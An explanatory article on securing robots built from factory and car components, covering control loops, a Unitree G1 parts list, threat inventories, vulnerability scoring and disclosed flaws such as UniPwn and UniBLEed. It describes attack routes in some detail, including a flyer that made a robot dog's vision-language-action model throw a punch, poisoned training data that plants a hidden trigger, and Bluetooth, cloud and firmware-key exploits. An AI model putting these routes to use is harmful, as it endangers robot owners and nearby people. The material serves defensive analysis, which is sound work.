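# Securing robots built from the same parts as factory machines and cars

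## What robots share with factories and cars

A cyber-physical system (CPS), such as a power plant, car or robot, is a machine in which computers sense and control a physical process. Robot security is the practice of keeping a robot under its owner's control, and its movements within safe limits, when someone tries to interfere. The field is young, but engineers first developed most of the kinds of hardware in robots for factories, cars, drones and phones, and researchers have spent decades attacking and defending that hardware. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed how that work applies to embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot's or vehicle's body. They judged the older attacks still highly relevant because robots "still rely on the same physical components".

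### One turn of the control loop

Every cyber-physical system (CPS) runs a control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, estimating, deciding and moving. In a simple case such as cruise control, a sensor measures the speed, a computer compares it with the speed the driver set, and the engine delivers slightly more or less power, many times a second. A walking robot goes through the same cycle with more sensors and several computers.

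*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) documents the loop on a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree that is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg. The robot had to walk to a chosen point without hitting anything. Its camera supplied 15 images a second, and its LiDAR, a laser distance scanner, supplied about 7 scans a second. Sensors inside the body measured its motion and the position, speed and force of its joints about 200 times a second. A state estimator, a program that combines sensor readings to estimate position, speed and posture, calculated the robot's location and heading. A simple controller used that estimate to compute a walking speed and a turning rate. A computer outside the robot checked each command for safety and replaced it when necessary. Unitree's walking software then turned the command into joint movements,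 the motors moved, and the sensors measured the result.

Different stages of the loop run at different rates. In *BeamDojo* (2025), a project that trained a G1 to walk on sparse footholds, the terrain map updated 10 times a second, the learned policy that chose movements ran 50 times a second, and the joint controller 500 times. One wrong map could therefore affect 50 cycles of the joint controller before the next map replaced it. The joint controller was of a standard type, which in its simplest form computes

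torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) − damping × measured speed.

The torque calculation uses the measured angle directly. With a stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian (an illustrative figure), a sensor that reads 0.1 radian too low adds 5 newton-metres of unwanted torque, even though every program is working as designed.

### What each part does

An inertial sensor combines a gyroscope, which measures how fast the body is turning, with an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, including the pull of gravity. Cars use inertial sensors for stability control, and legged robots use them to stay upright. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid that falls over because an attacker has tampered with its gyroscope. An encoder measures the angle of a shaft, which gives the position of a joint or the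 distance a wheel has rolled. A satellite receiver computes its position and the exact time from the radio signals of systems such as GPS. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to measure distances to surrounding surfaces. A camera records an image, and a depth camera also estimates the distance to each point.

An actuator, such as a motor or valve, turns a command into motion or force. Electric motors need a motor drive, the electronics that convert a command into currents in the windings. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a two-armed research robot whose host computer sends new targets 1,000 times a second to ready-made drives. The drives run faster control loops and report position, speed and estimated torque. Each drive is a small computer whose software somebody could alter. In a factory, the commands often come from a programmable controller, a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its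 inputs, runs a fixed program and sets its outputs. Mobile robots mostly use general-purpose processors for that job.

A bus is a shared internal network that carries messages between a machine's computers, sensors and actuators. Engineers designed the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus for cars in the 1980s. EtherCAT is a faster bus from factory automation. *Time-Sensitive Networking for robotics* (2018) explains that equipment makers modified Ethernet because the off-the-shelf version did not suit time-critical work such as coordinating many motors. The table-tennis robot in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) depends on EtherCAT. Its control computer sends a target position to each Yaskawa servo amplifier, a factory motor drive, every millisecond, and all the devices on the bus stay synchronized to within a microsecond.

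Middleware passes messages between a robot's programs. Robots mainly use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) running over DDS (Data Distribution Service). ROS 2 lets developers split a robot's software into small programs, so that one can publish camera images, for example, and another can subscribe to them. DDS helps these programs find each other and delivers their messages. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, describes robots as "networks of networks" because the same data may pass between programs on one chip, then between computers, then along a bus to a motor.

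### Inside a Unitree G1

Analysts at the brokerage China Post Securities took apart a basic G1 and published their findings in March 2026. Their parts list, reported in Wallstreetcn's *Hardcore Teardown of Unitree G1 Robot* (2026), totals about 41,600 yuan for a robot that sells for 85,000. Mayoral-Vilches had opened a G1 the year before and also found serious security flaws in its software. *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026) reports that the robot has one inertial sensor in its torso and another inside the LiDAR, and that the researchers combined the two because the head wobbles during fast movement.

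| Part | In the G1 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | RealSense D435i | Intel, 1,869 yuan |
| LiDAR | Livox Mid-360 | DJI, 3,840 yuan |
| Inertial sensors | One in the torso, one in the LiDAR | LiDAR unit from DJI; torso supplier unnamed |
| Encoders | Two per joint | Part of the joint module |
| Motors and drives | 23 joints, each with motor, gearbox and drive board | Unitree's own motors and boards |
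| Main computer | RK3588-series chip, Linux with real-time changes | Rockchip chip |
| Bus to the joints | Probably CAN | Automotive standard |
| Middleware | ROS 2 Foxy over CycloneDDS | Open source |
| Satellite receiver | None listed | |
| Programmable controller | None listed | |

The bus is the least certain entry. Wallstreetcn reports that commands reach the joints over CAN. *Deep Dismantling of Unitree G1 Knee Joint Actuator*, connector maker Amass's account of an engineer's teardown, describes two data wires running from joint to joint but does not establish whether they carried CAN or RS485, another two-wire standard.

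Some of the robot's parts are custom. Shin (2026), in *A Closer Look at a 18 Million Won Chinese Humanoid Robot*, puts the joints at about 66% of the parts cost, and their motors and drive boards are Unitree's own designs. This limits what a security engineer can borrow from work on factory machines and cars. A flaw in one manufacturer's drive software affects only machines that run that software, but a physical attack, such as using sound to shake the moving element in a gyroscope, may work on any sensor built the same way.

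### Why robot makers reuse them

The most obvious reason to build robots from shared parts is price. In *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, Chi, Liao and colleagues (2025) published the full bill for a 16 kg humanoid, which came to $4,312 at US prices. It used drone motors at $84 and $129, encoders at $3 each and a phone-grade inertial sensor at $13. They avoided specialised components partly because these can be hard to obtain. They bought everything except the 3D-printed structure from large online vendors, and most of it ships within a week.

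Timing further limits which networks a robot can use. *Silicone Ethernet (SEth)* (2026) explains that CAN and EtherCAT deliver messages with predictable delays on the order of a millisecond. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices compete for the radio channel, back off and retry, so their delays vary, which makes them poorly suited to control loops. AthenaZero's EtherCAT messages make the round trip in about 650 microseconds, which leaves time to spare in a one-millisecond cycle.

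Factory parts can also save certification work. Makers of industrial drives often have an outside body certify a safety function in the drive. A safety function is a protective function, such as an emergency stop or speed limit, that should work whatever the main controller does. The robot maker must still assess the whole machine, but the drive's safety function is already certified.

Another reason to reuse these parts is that engineers already know how to work with them. *Epically Powerful* (2025), an open-source package for wearable robots, controls three lines of ready-made actuators over CAN through an existing Python library. CAN had earlier moved from cars into factories for much the same reasons. *Application Layer Definition and Analyses of Controller Area Network Bus* describes a machine for assembling cable harnesses whose designers valued CAN's low cost, robustness, published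 standard and supply of devices with built-in CAN interfaces. Some robot builders make their own parts instead. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) presents a research robot whose designers custom-built almost every part, including the motor drivers and inertial sensor.

### The assumptions that came with the parts

In a 1980s car or on a closed production line, the manufacturer installed every device on the internal network, and outsiders could not reach that network. Checking who sent each message would have taken time and money for little visible gain. As a result, a CAN message carries no proof of its sender. Ma and colleagues note that many factory devices also accept commands with weak authentication or none, because the protocols' designers assumed that the network's perimeter would keep intruders out. ROS 2 offers encryption, authentication and access control, but developers have to switch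 them on.

A modern robot no longer meets those conditions. Unitree lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and over-the-air software updates among the G1's features. Anyone who gets from one of those connections to the internal network gains the same trust that the network's designers gave their own components. Parts that are easy to connect add to the exposure. Chi and colleagues' actuators need only power and a CAN connection, so a builder can easily rearrange them into a four-legged robot. An intruder's device would need no more than that.

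Ma and colleagues sort the older attacks on cyber-physical systems (CPS) into four groups, each of which breaks a different assumption: that sensor readings are accurate, that disturbances are bounded, that commands are authentic, and that messages arrive on time.

Attackers can spoof a sensor or receiver, making it accept a false signal as real, without access to the computers. Researchers have diverted drones and vehicles with counterfeit satellite signals, made LiDAR units register nonexistent obstacles, and used sound to cause false motion readings in gyroscopes.

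The assumption about disturbances is more mathematical. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of a robot's position error in each cycle, while bumps and noise add at most 1 mm:

next error = 0.9 × present error + disturbance.

A designer can prove that an error starting from zero will never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 mm. If the disturbances are random and spread evenly between −1 and +1 mm, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is only about 1.3 mm. An attacker who pushes 1 mm in the same direction every cycle can bring the error almost to 10 mm while staying within the range the designer allowed for. If the attacker can push harder than 1 mm, the proof no longer applies. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which well-timed disturbances beyond the designer's limits destabilised controllers that were provably stable under their design conditions.

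The best-known demonstrations of false commands come from cars. Koscher and colleagues, and later Miller and Valasek, showed that an attacker with access to the CAN bus could override the driver by sending messages that the car's components accepted. False commands tend to leave the least time to respond because they go straight to a motor or brake.

Late messages do damage even when their content is correct, because the controller then corrects an error that has already changed. Ma and colleagues describe Chronos, an attack by Li and colleagues in which a program without special privileges disturbed the timing of a drone's software enough to cause loss of control. Delays also occur without an attacker. In a G1 project described in *Physical AI* (2026), LiDAR data and robot-state messages shared one software pipeline and substantially delayed each other until the developers sent less LiDAR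 data and moved it through shared memory. The G1 system in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) guards against such delays by running the joint-control program as a real-time process that never waits for the slower planner.

### Accidents and adversaries

In engineering, safety concerns accidents caused by worn parts, software faults or human mistakes, while security concerns adversaries. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that a drifting sensor and a deliberately falsified one can put a robot into the same corrupted state and cause the same collision. Engineers can rely less on probability when the cause is an attacker. Two LiDARs seldom fail by chance in the same second, so a second unit protects well against breakdowns, but an attacker can target both. Giaretta and Loutfi describe a subtler attack that leaves a humanoid's gyroscope running but slows its reports just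 enough to tip the robot over, since a dead sensor would be easier to notice. A safety case based on random failures is of little use in assessing the risk of either attack.

### A learned model in the loop

The industrial robots of the 1980s and 1990s followed predefined rules, and engineers could check them against a specification. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its behaviour comes from training, and nobody can predict what it will do in each situation. It also lets more inputs steer the robot, including the wording of a request and any object or written sign in the camera's view. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, draws on more than 500 papers about vision, language and multimodal models because robots can inherit those models' weaknesses.

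*FRoM-W1* (2026) reports language-directed control of two Unitree humanoids, the H1 and the G1, without changes to their hardware. The language model ran on a separate workstation.

The example robot, invented to make the quantities concrete, weighs 60 kg, moves on wheels at up to 1.5 m/s, and carries a camera, a LiDAR, an inertial sensor and wheel encoders. Its software runs on ROS 2. A VLA decides 5 times a second, and a controller commands the arm's seven joints 250 times a second over a 1 Mbit/s CAN bus, the same bus speed and message rate that Chi and colleagues chose. At top speed the robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 60 × 1.5² = 67.5 joules, about that of a 7 kg weight after a one-metre fall. Between one VLA decision and the next, the robot travels 30 cm at that speed and each arm joint receives 50 commands. A false message on the bus can therefore move the arm well before the VLA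 has processed another image.

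## Listing the parts and deciding who could attack them

Before protecting a robot, a security engineer needs to know every point where a false message or reading could enter. To find these points, the engineer draws the control loop, marks every part and connection, writes down what each one accepts without checking, and traces how a false value there would reach a motor.

### Drawing the loop

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run large pretrained models. It divides such a robot into seven components, which make a useful checklist for the drawing. Perception turns the surroundings into data, planning breaks an instruction into steps, and a policy chooses each action. Kinematic control converts the action into movements the joints can make, and the execution hardware performs them. The other two components are the middleware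 and the outside infrastructure, which includes cloud services, stored data and software suppliers. In the example robot, the VLA is both planner and policy.

Connections are easier to miss than parts. *From bits to atoms* places the main ones at three boundaries: drivers and buses link the hardware to the system software, ROS 2 messages link the system software to the programs that make decisions, and network links and updates connect the robot to the cloud. The drawing should also show connections that are unused in normal operation, such as service ports.

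An engineer can often trace the effect of a false value with a little arithmetic. If the example robot's wheel encoders read 10% low, the speed controller receives a reading of 1.35 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, and adds power until the reading reaches 1.5 m/s. The robot is then moving at 1.5 / 0.9 = 1.67 m/s, with 83 joules of kinetic energy instead of 67.5. If the program that enforces the speed limit reads the same encoders, it will not detect the excess, so the engineer should mark that shared dependence on the drawing. It also helps to work backwards from each motor and ask what could change its commands, because this reveals attack routes that start outside the control loop, such as a software update.

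The table lists the main entries for the example robot, assuming it also has a cloud account for tasks and updates and a separate safety controller for its emergency stop.

| Part or connection | What it accepts without checking | Who could falsify it | How the false value reaches a motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Any object or writing in view | Someone nearby | The VLA chooses a wrong action, and 50 arm commands follow before its next decision |
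| LiDAR | Any light pulse with plausible timing | Someone nearby | The robot brakes for nothing, or fails to brake |
| Inertial sensor | Any vibration that reaches the chip | Someone nearby with a sound source | The state estimator reports a false turn and the wheels correct for it |
| Wheel encoders | Any signal on their wires | Someone who can touch the wiring | The speed controller drives too fast or too slowly |
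| CAN bus | Any message in the right format | Someone at a port, or an intruder on a connected computer | A joint can move within one 4-millisecond cycle |
| ROS 2 messages | Any program on the network, unless the developer turned on access control | Someone on the wireless network | A false speed target goes to the wheels |
| VLA | Its training data | Someone who can alter that data | A particular scene sets off an unsafe movement |
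| Cloud and update link | Anyone with a valid login | Someone with a stolen or over-privileged account | Altered software can command any motor |
| Safety controller | Anyone with its password | Someone on the internal network | The motors keep running when they should stop |

Gong and colleagues classify each risk by where it enters the system, even if the harm appears elsewhere. Using the same rule in a parts inventory prevents duplicate entries. For example, a poisoned model goes in the VLA's row, even though the arm does the damage.

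### What each attacker can reach

An engineer can rarely know an attacker's motives or skill, but can check what an attacker in a given position could reach.

Someone standing near the robot can aim light, sound or radio signals at its sensors, or hold up a sign. *Physical AI* describes a demonstration at a Taiwanese security conference in 2026 by researchers from VicOne, a car and robot security company. They had trained a robot dog's VLA to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting stance when it saw a boxer. When they held a flyer with bold text about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch. The attack needed only a sheet of paper, but VicOne had trained the model itself for a simple task, so the demonstration is weak evidence about commercial models. An attacker limited to such signals cannot command a motor directly or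 read the robot's files, and must stay within range.

An attacker who joins the robot's Wi-Fi or connects by Bluetooth can contact any program listening there. What else the attacker can reach depends on how well the maker separated the networks. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records that wheeled factory robots from the Danish company MiR exposed their ROS messages on every network connection, including poorly secured wireless ones. The attacker may also be able to reach the learned model. Hugging Face's LeRobot, an open-source toolkit for robot learning, can run a model on a separate server. According to OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026), a flaw let attackers run their own code through that server without logging in, and no patch was available at the time. A wireless attacker can reach the CAN bus only through a computer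 connected to both networks, such as the example robot's main computer.

An attacker who logs in to the cloud service doesn't need to be near the robot, and one mistake by the maker can expose many robots at once. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that an attacker could use a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum to command others in the same cloud region, a flaw the company has since fixed. An intruder in the cloud can do only what the service allows, and internet delays make it impractical to steer a joint 250 times a second. Neither limit applies if the service lets the intruder install altered software on the robot.

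Someone who can touch a port can connect a device directly to the CAN bus and bypass every password on the wireless side. To do this, the attacker needs time alone with each robot. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, point out that general scoring systems assume machines sit in guarded server rooms. They distinguish robots in public places, such as an airport, from those in restricted areas, such as a hospital, and from isolated robots on a production line.

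An attacker can tamper with training data without going near a robot. If the attack works, every robot that runs the model will have the fault. But the attacker cannot adjust the attack as it happens or be sure that the planted behaviour will survive further training, and any limits that other programs place on the model's output still apply.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the target. Gong and colleagues record how much of it an attacker must see for each attack, from nothing to the complete internal design. If a company builds its robot on a published model, every attacker can inspect that component in full.

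### Three chains from attack to movement

*From bits to atoms* describes three ways in which an attack can spread through a robot.

The spoofed-sensor chain starts with a laser pulse aimed at a sensor. The perception software reports an object that does not exist, the planner reacts to it, and the robot brakes hard. On the example robot, this attack is usually less dangerous than the reverse, which hides a real obstacle. The false reading passes through several programs before it affects the motors, and engineers can add a check at each one.

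In the compromised-middleware chain, an unauthenticated program joins the DDS network and publishes a false speed target, which pushes the motor beyond its safe range. The command bypasses the camera, the planner and the VLA, so a better model would not help. The defence has to authenticate the message or limit how the motor responds to it.

A poisoned-data attack can take months. An attacker adds altered recordings of robot movements to a training set, and training builds a hidden response into the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Later, a particular scene triggers that response and the robot makes an unsafe movement. The tampering may have happened long before the accident and somewhere else, and logs from that day may show only that the model produced a bad action.

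The survey presents these chains as illustrations and leaves a complete classification to future research. MiR's robots had a weakness that fits none of them, because exploiting it requires no false sensor reading or motor command. MiR's *PSA-002* says that robots shipped before June 2020 had default wireless passwords, which let someone within Wi-Fi range onto the internal network. According to MiR's *PSA-007* (2021), an attacker on that network could use another default password to access the safety controller and disable the emergency stop. *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, adds that navigation would keep working normally, so the change would be hard to notice before something went wrong. Newer MiR robots have unique passwords, but an inventory should also trace what happens when a protective signal never arrives.

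### What published flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, published a database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79%) describe flaws that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65%) describe flaws that attackers could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that the flaws in 81 of these 255 records (32%) could have serious physical effects.

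These figures support checking the wireless and network connections early. Only 8 of the 1,134 records required an attacker to touch the hardware. Another 229 were neither remote nor physical, and many of these presumably required an attacker who could already run software on the machine.

The small number of hands-on flaws does not show that physical attacks are rare, because vulnerability databases mostly record mistakes in particular products, which a maker can correct with an update. A laser attack that causes false LiDAR readings exploits the way the sensor works, so often no one files a record for it. Poisoned training data may go unrecorded for a similar reason.

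The records also reflect where researchers have looked. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues found very few robot flaws in the main public register in 2018, and blamed this partly on manufacturers' reluctance to show weakness. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), the paper behind an earlier collection, argued that existing databases held too little information about robots and were biased. The growth to 255 robot records may be due as much to more research as to less secure robots. A popular, inexpensive model that many researchers have taken apart can have more records than a less secure one that nobody has tested.

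The number of records also doesn't measure attacks or exposed machines. One entry may describe a laboratory prototype and another a product in thousands of warehouses. The physical-effects figure is the group's own judgement, and its organisers have a commercial connection to the subject, since the Robotic Hacking Village describes itself as the work of researchers at VicOne. An owner can use the database to find known flaws in a particular robot, and Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* recommends keeping a register of them. The percentages don't show how likely someone is to attack that robot.

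### Deciding which risks come first

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate a software flaw. It produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the calculation is

ease = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user action

damage = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

score = ease + damage, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

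C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means an attacker can read data, change it or make the system unusable. Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. Reach is 0.85 for an attack over the internet and 0.2 for one that needs physical contact. None of these terms measures whether an attack could injure someone.

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to fill that gap. It divides reach into finer categories, multiplies ease by a factor that grows with the flaw's age, and adds 1.2 × H inside the square brackets. H is 0.15 for possible damage to the surroundings and 0.35 for possible harm to people. The possibility of injury therefore adds 6.42 × 1.2 × 0.35 = 2.7 points.

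Carmakers use a broader threat analysis from the ISO/SAE 21434 standard. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how analysts start with a threat, such as false CAN messages to the brakes, and rate the damage to road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, with separate ratings for safety, money, operation and privacy. They then judge how feasible each attack path is. The software company Siemens lists five factors for judging feasibility: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. A matrix combines damage and feasibility into a risk level from 1 to 5.

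The methods can rate the same flaw very differently. Small robots from the Korean company Robotis let anyone who could reach them over a network move their joints without logging in. CVSS assumes an internet attack, which gives 3.89 for ease and 5.18 for damage, a total of 9.1, or "critical". Mayoral Vilches and colleagues reasoned that the robots usually sit on a local network in a home or similar place, and that an attacker would often need physical access as well. They multiplied 0.62 by 0.4 to get a reach of 0.248, which lowered the score to 6.4. The flaw's age raised it to 6.6, and possible damage to the surroundings raised it to 7.7, or "high". Most of these robots were toys or teaching aids with little physical force, so a car-style analysis could reasonably call the damage negligible. The software company itemis explains that in the standard's example matrix, a negligible rating gives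 a risk level of 1, the lowest, however easy the attack is.

RVSS has its own weaknesses. It gave the maximum score of 10 both to a flaw in a slow telepresence robot that the researchers thought posed little danger and to one that could disable the safety mechanisms of an industrial arm. The paper also gives three different values (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) for the age factor for flaws one to three years old; the published Robotis score matches 1.2.

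A high CVSS score doesn't show whether an attacker could disable a robot's emergency stop. The MiR flaw that could allow this scores 9.8, as does the one in MiR's *PSA-003* (2021), where default passwords for the web interface let an attacker control the robot but leave the emergency stop working. MiR's own customer-risk rating is "critical" for the first flaw and "high" for the second. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU57189 Improper access control in Mobile Industrial Robots products* (2021) rates the emergency-stop flaw only "medium", with no effect outside the vulnerable system.

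FIRST's specification for version 4 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* covers injury, but only the organisation using the robot can make it count towards the score. That organisation's safety setting applies when a major injury or worse is predictable. A supplier can also attach a safety label, but this doesn't change the score. Medical devices raised a similar problem, and MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2019) gives their makers separate guidance on scoring.

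CVSS is still useful for sorting newly published flaws, since most already have a score. The car method suits the inventory better because it rates each attack path separately. A false CAN message that swings the example robot's arm into a person causes the same injury whether the attacker plugs into a service port or comes in over Wi-Fi and through the main computer. If the robot works in a locked laboratory with a weak wireless password, an attacker using the port has to get past the door and spend time alone with the machine, while one using Wi-Fi can attack from the car park. The wireless path therefore gets the higher risk level, and the engineer should close it first.

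## Securing Bluetooth, apps, cloud accounts and updates

In early 2000 the sewage pumps of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began stopping for no apparent reason, and alarms failed to reach the control room. As Abrams and Weiss recount in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, the council's 142 pumping stations communicated by radio, and the system accepted commands from anyone with the right equipment and a valid station number. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, and the council had since refused him a job. He drove around the area with one of the contractor's station computers, a laptop and a two-way radio, and interfered with the system at least 46 times. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds.

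The council first suspected faults in the new equipment and had the contractor reinstall it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022), nobody was logging the radio traffic at that stage, so the engineers could not see the false commands. Once they began recording it, an investigator found false messages that carried station 14's number, although the station was working properly. He renumbered the real station as 3, so that any message from "station 14" had to be false. The intruder then switched to using number 1 in the false messages. The engineers confirmed on 16 March that a person was causing the faults, but the sewage overflowed ten days later, and police did not stop Boden's car until 23 April. The attack cost the council A$176,000 and the contractor more than A$500,000.

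INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes a very similar weakness in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Its control link had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could record the traffic between the operator's tablet and the robot, imitate it and send any valid command. An attacker would need less than Boden, who needed the contractor's own equipment and software, because the robot's link is based on MAVLink, a publicly documented protocol, and works over Wi-Fi and mobile-phone networks.

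INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) covers a later version of the controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and operate the emergency stop. A separate flaw let an attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE lists no fix for either set of flaws.

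### The routes into a robot dog

In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for every route into the Go2, Unitree's robot dog. They recorded its Bluetooth traffic, reverse-engineered the phone app, altered the app's requests to the cloud and probed the robot's ports. They found ten flaws and report no response from Unitree.

A new robot needs its owner's Wi-Fi password, which the phone app sends over Bluetooth. The Go2 and its app encrypted these messages with a key that was the same for every robot and stored in every copy of the app. To prove it was genuine, the app sent the same phrase, encrypted with that key, every time. Anyone who extracted the key could pose as the app or read the Wi-Fi password from a recording of the Bluetooth traffic during setup.

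A sound setup procedure uses a fresh challenge each time. The robot sends a random number, and the phone returns

answer = F(device key, random number),

where F is a function that nobody can compute without the key. An old answer is useless because the number has changed. A tester with two robots can check this by recording the setup of one, then replaying the recording to both. Neither should accept it.

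An attacker can also reach the robot through the phone that runs its app. When an app connects to a server, it should check the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. The Go2's app accepted any certificate, so someone on the same network could pose as Unitree's cloud and read or change the traffic. The app also ran a small relay that forwarded movement commands from any other app on the phone. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, altered ready-made actions stored in the app's database so that pressing a button on a Go2's controller ran his own code on the robot. A security engineer should therefore test the robot with a phone already under an attacker's control, checking that the app rejects a false certificate and that the robot rejects commands from other apps.

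The Go2's cloud service assigned the robot to the first account that claimed it. A claim required the robot's serial number and a Bluetooth exchange that used the shared key. An attacker within range could claim a new robot before its buyer finished the setup, or one that had just been reset. The request to give up ownership was also weak, because it relied on the app's login and required nothing from the robot. To test the cloud service, an engineer should try every sensitive request from a second account that doesn't own the robot.

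Once the Go2 joined a Wi-Fi network, any device on that network could try to log in to its operating system. Every Go2 shipped with the same simple password, and owners didn't have to change it. Someone who logged in could alter the control programs or disable safety software without going through the app, the cloud or the AI model. Cars have been hacked through remote connections too, most famously in Miller and Valasek's attack on a Jeep. Testers can check for this weakness by connecting a laptop to the robot's network, listing every service the robot offers, and trying to use each one without a robot-specific login.

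Debug ports let engineers read and repair a device's memory. Huang and colleagues copied the Go2's entire storage through its USB port without a password, and they report that anyone could also write altered software back through the port. The Vision 60 has three network sockets and a USB-C port that accepted any device. INCIBE points out that an attacker could plug in a small Wi-Fi access point there. This would take a minute alone with the robot, and the attacker would have a wireless connection until someone noticed the device.

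An attacker who changes a robot's firmware, the software stored in it to run its hardware, gains the most lasting control. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), published by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), reports that Unitree encrypted its updates with the same secret key that the robot used to decrypt them, and that this key was in the robot's own software. Anyone who extracted the key could open an update, change it and repack it, and the robot could not distinguish the result from a genuine update. The update file also contained a checksum, a short number computed from its contents. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can compute a new one.

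The flaw affected all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. There was no publicly known way to deliver a false update to a robot without its owner's knowledge, according to the entry. An attacker would need a second flaw to do that. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports.

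### Encryption and telemetry in the G1

Unitree secured parts of the G1 better. Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot protects its configuration files with two layers of encryption. Every G1 uses the same key for the outer layer, and he recovered it. The inner layer depends on identifiers specific to each robot, and more than 500 attempts failed to break it. He judged the security design probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far and gave it a B+. In comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry, he also credited it with having no hard-coded secrets, which seems inconsistent with the shared outer key.

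On 9 September 2025 he also captured ten minutes of the robot's telemetry, the status data it sends to its maker, just before it was encrypted. The G1 sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds to servers that he traced to China. The reports covered the battery, the joints, the robot's orientation and the programs it was running. He found no notice to the owner, request for consent or way to opt out.

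It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound or pictures. The summary of his study says that it did, but the captured reports contain neither. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, acknowledged that their limited inspection could not confirm it. The amount of data also argues against continuous video. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of

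187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second,

which is far too little. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 Mbit/s, but at that average speed the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes, so the figure may describe a brief burst. The status reports do not account for everything either. Three of them make up only about 14 kilobytes, and most of the remaining traffic is unexplained. The robot does have microphones, a camera and software that can stream video to a cloud service, so an owner who works with confidential material has good reason to block the connection until someone finds out what it carries.

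The G1 restarts its telemetry programs if someone stops them, and its encrypted files make the server addresses hard to change. Mayoral-Vilches recommends a firewall that blocks the telemetry servers, but the robot's update program uses them too, so the owner would have to find another way to install security fixes. Cutting the robot off from all networks is the only certain protection, and he accepts that this severely limits what it can do.

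### UniPwn and UniBLEed

The shared Bluetooth key led to the first major public takeover of a commercial humanoid, as far as IEEE Spectrum could tell (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the attack, called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which shared firmware. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use the key to pose as the owner's app and send the robot a Wi-Fi name or password with a command hidden in it. When the robot tried to connect, it ran the command with root access, which gives full control of its operating system. Makris had already published the key in July. Huang and colleagues found the same key in the Go2's app, although they describe all ten of their flaws as previously undocumented.

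Makris and Finisterre released a demonstration that only restarted the robot. They warned that a compromised robot could search for others nearby and take them over in the same way. They had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Laflamme's UniBLEed attack, published on 27 August 2026, got past a better design. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. The robot would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. The owner's app was supposed to send this copy to the cloud and receive the usable key. However, the cloud decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that account owned the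 robot.

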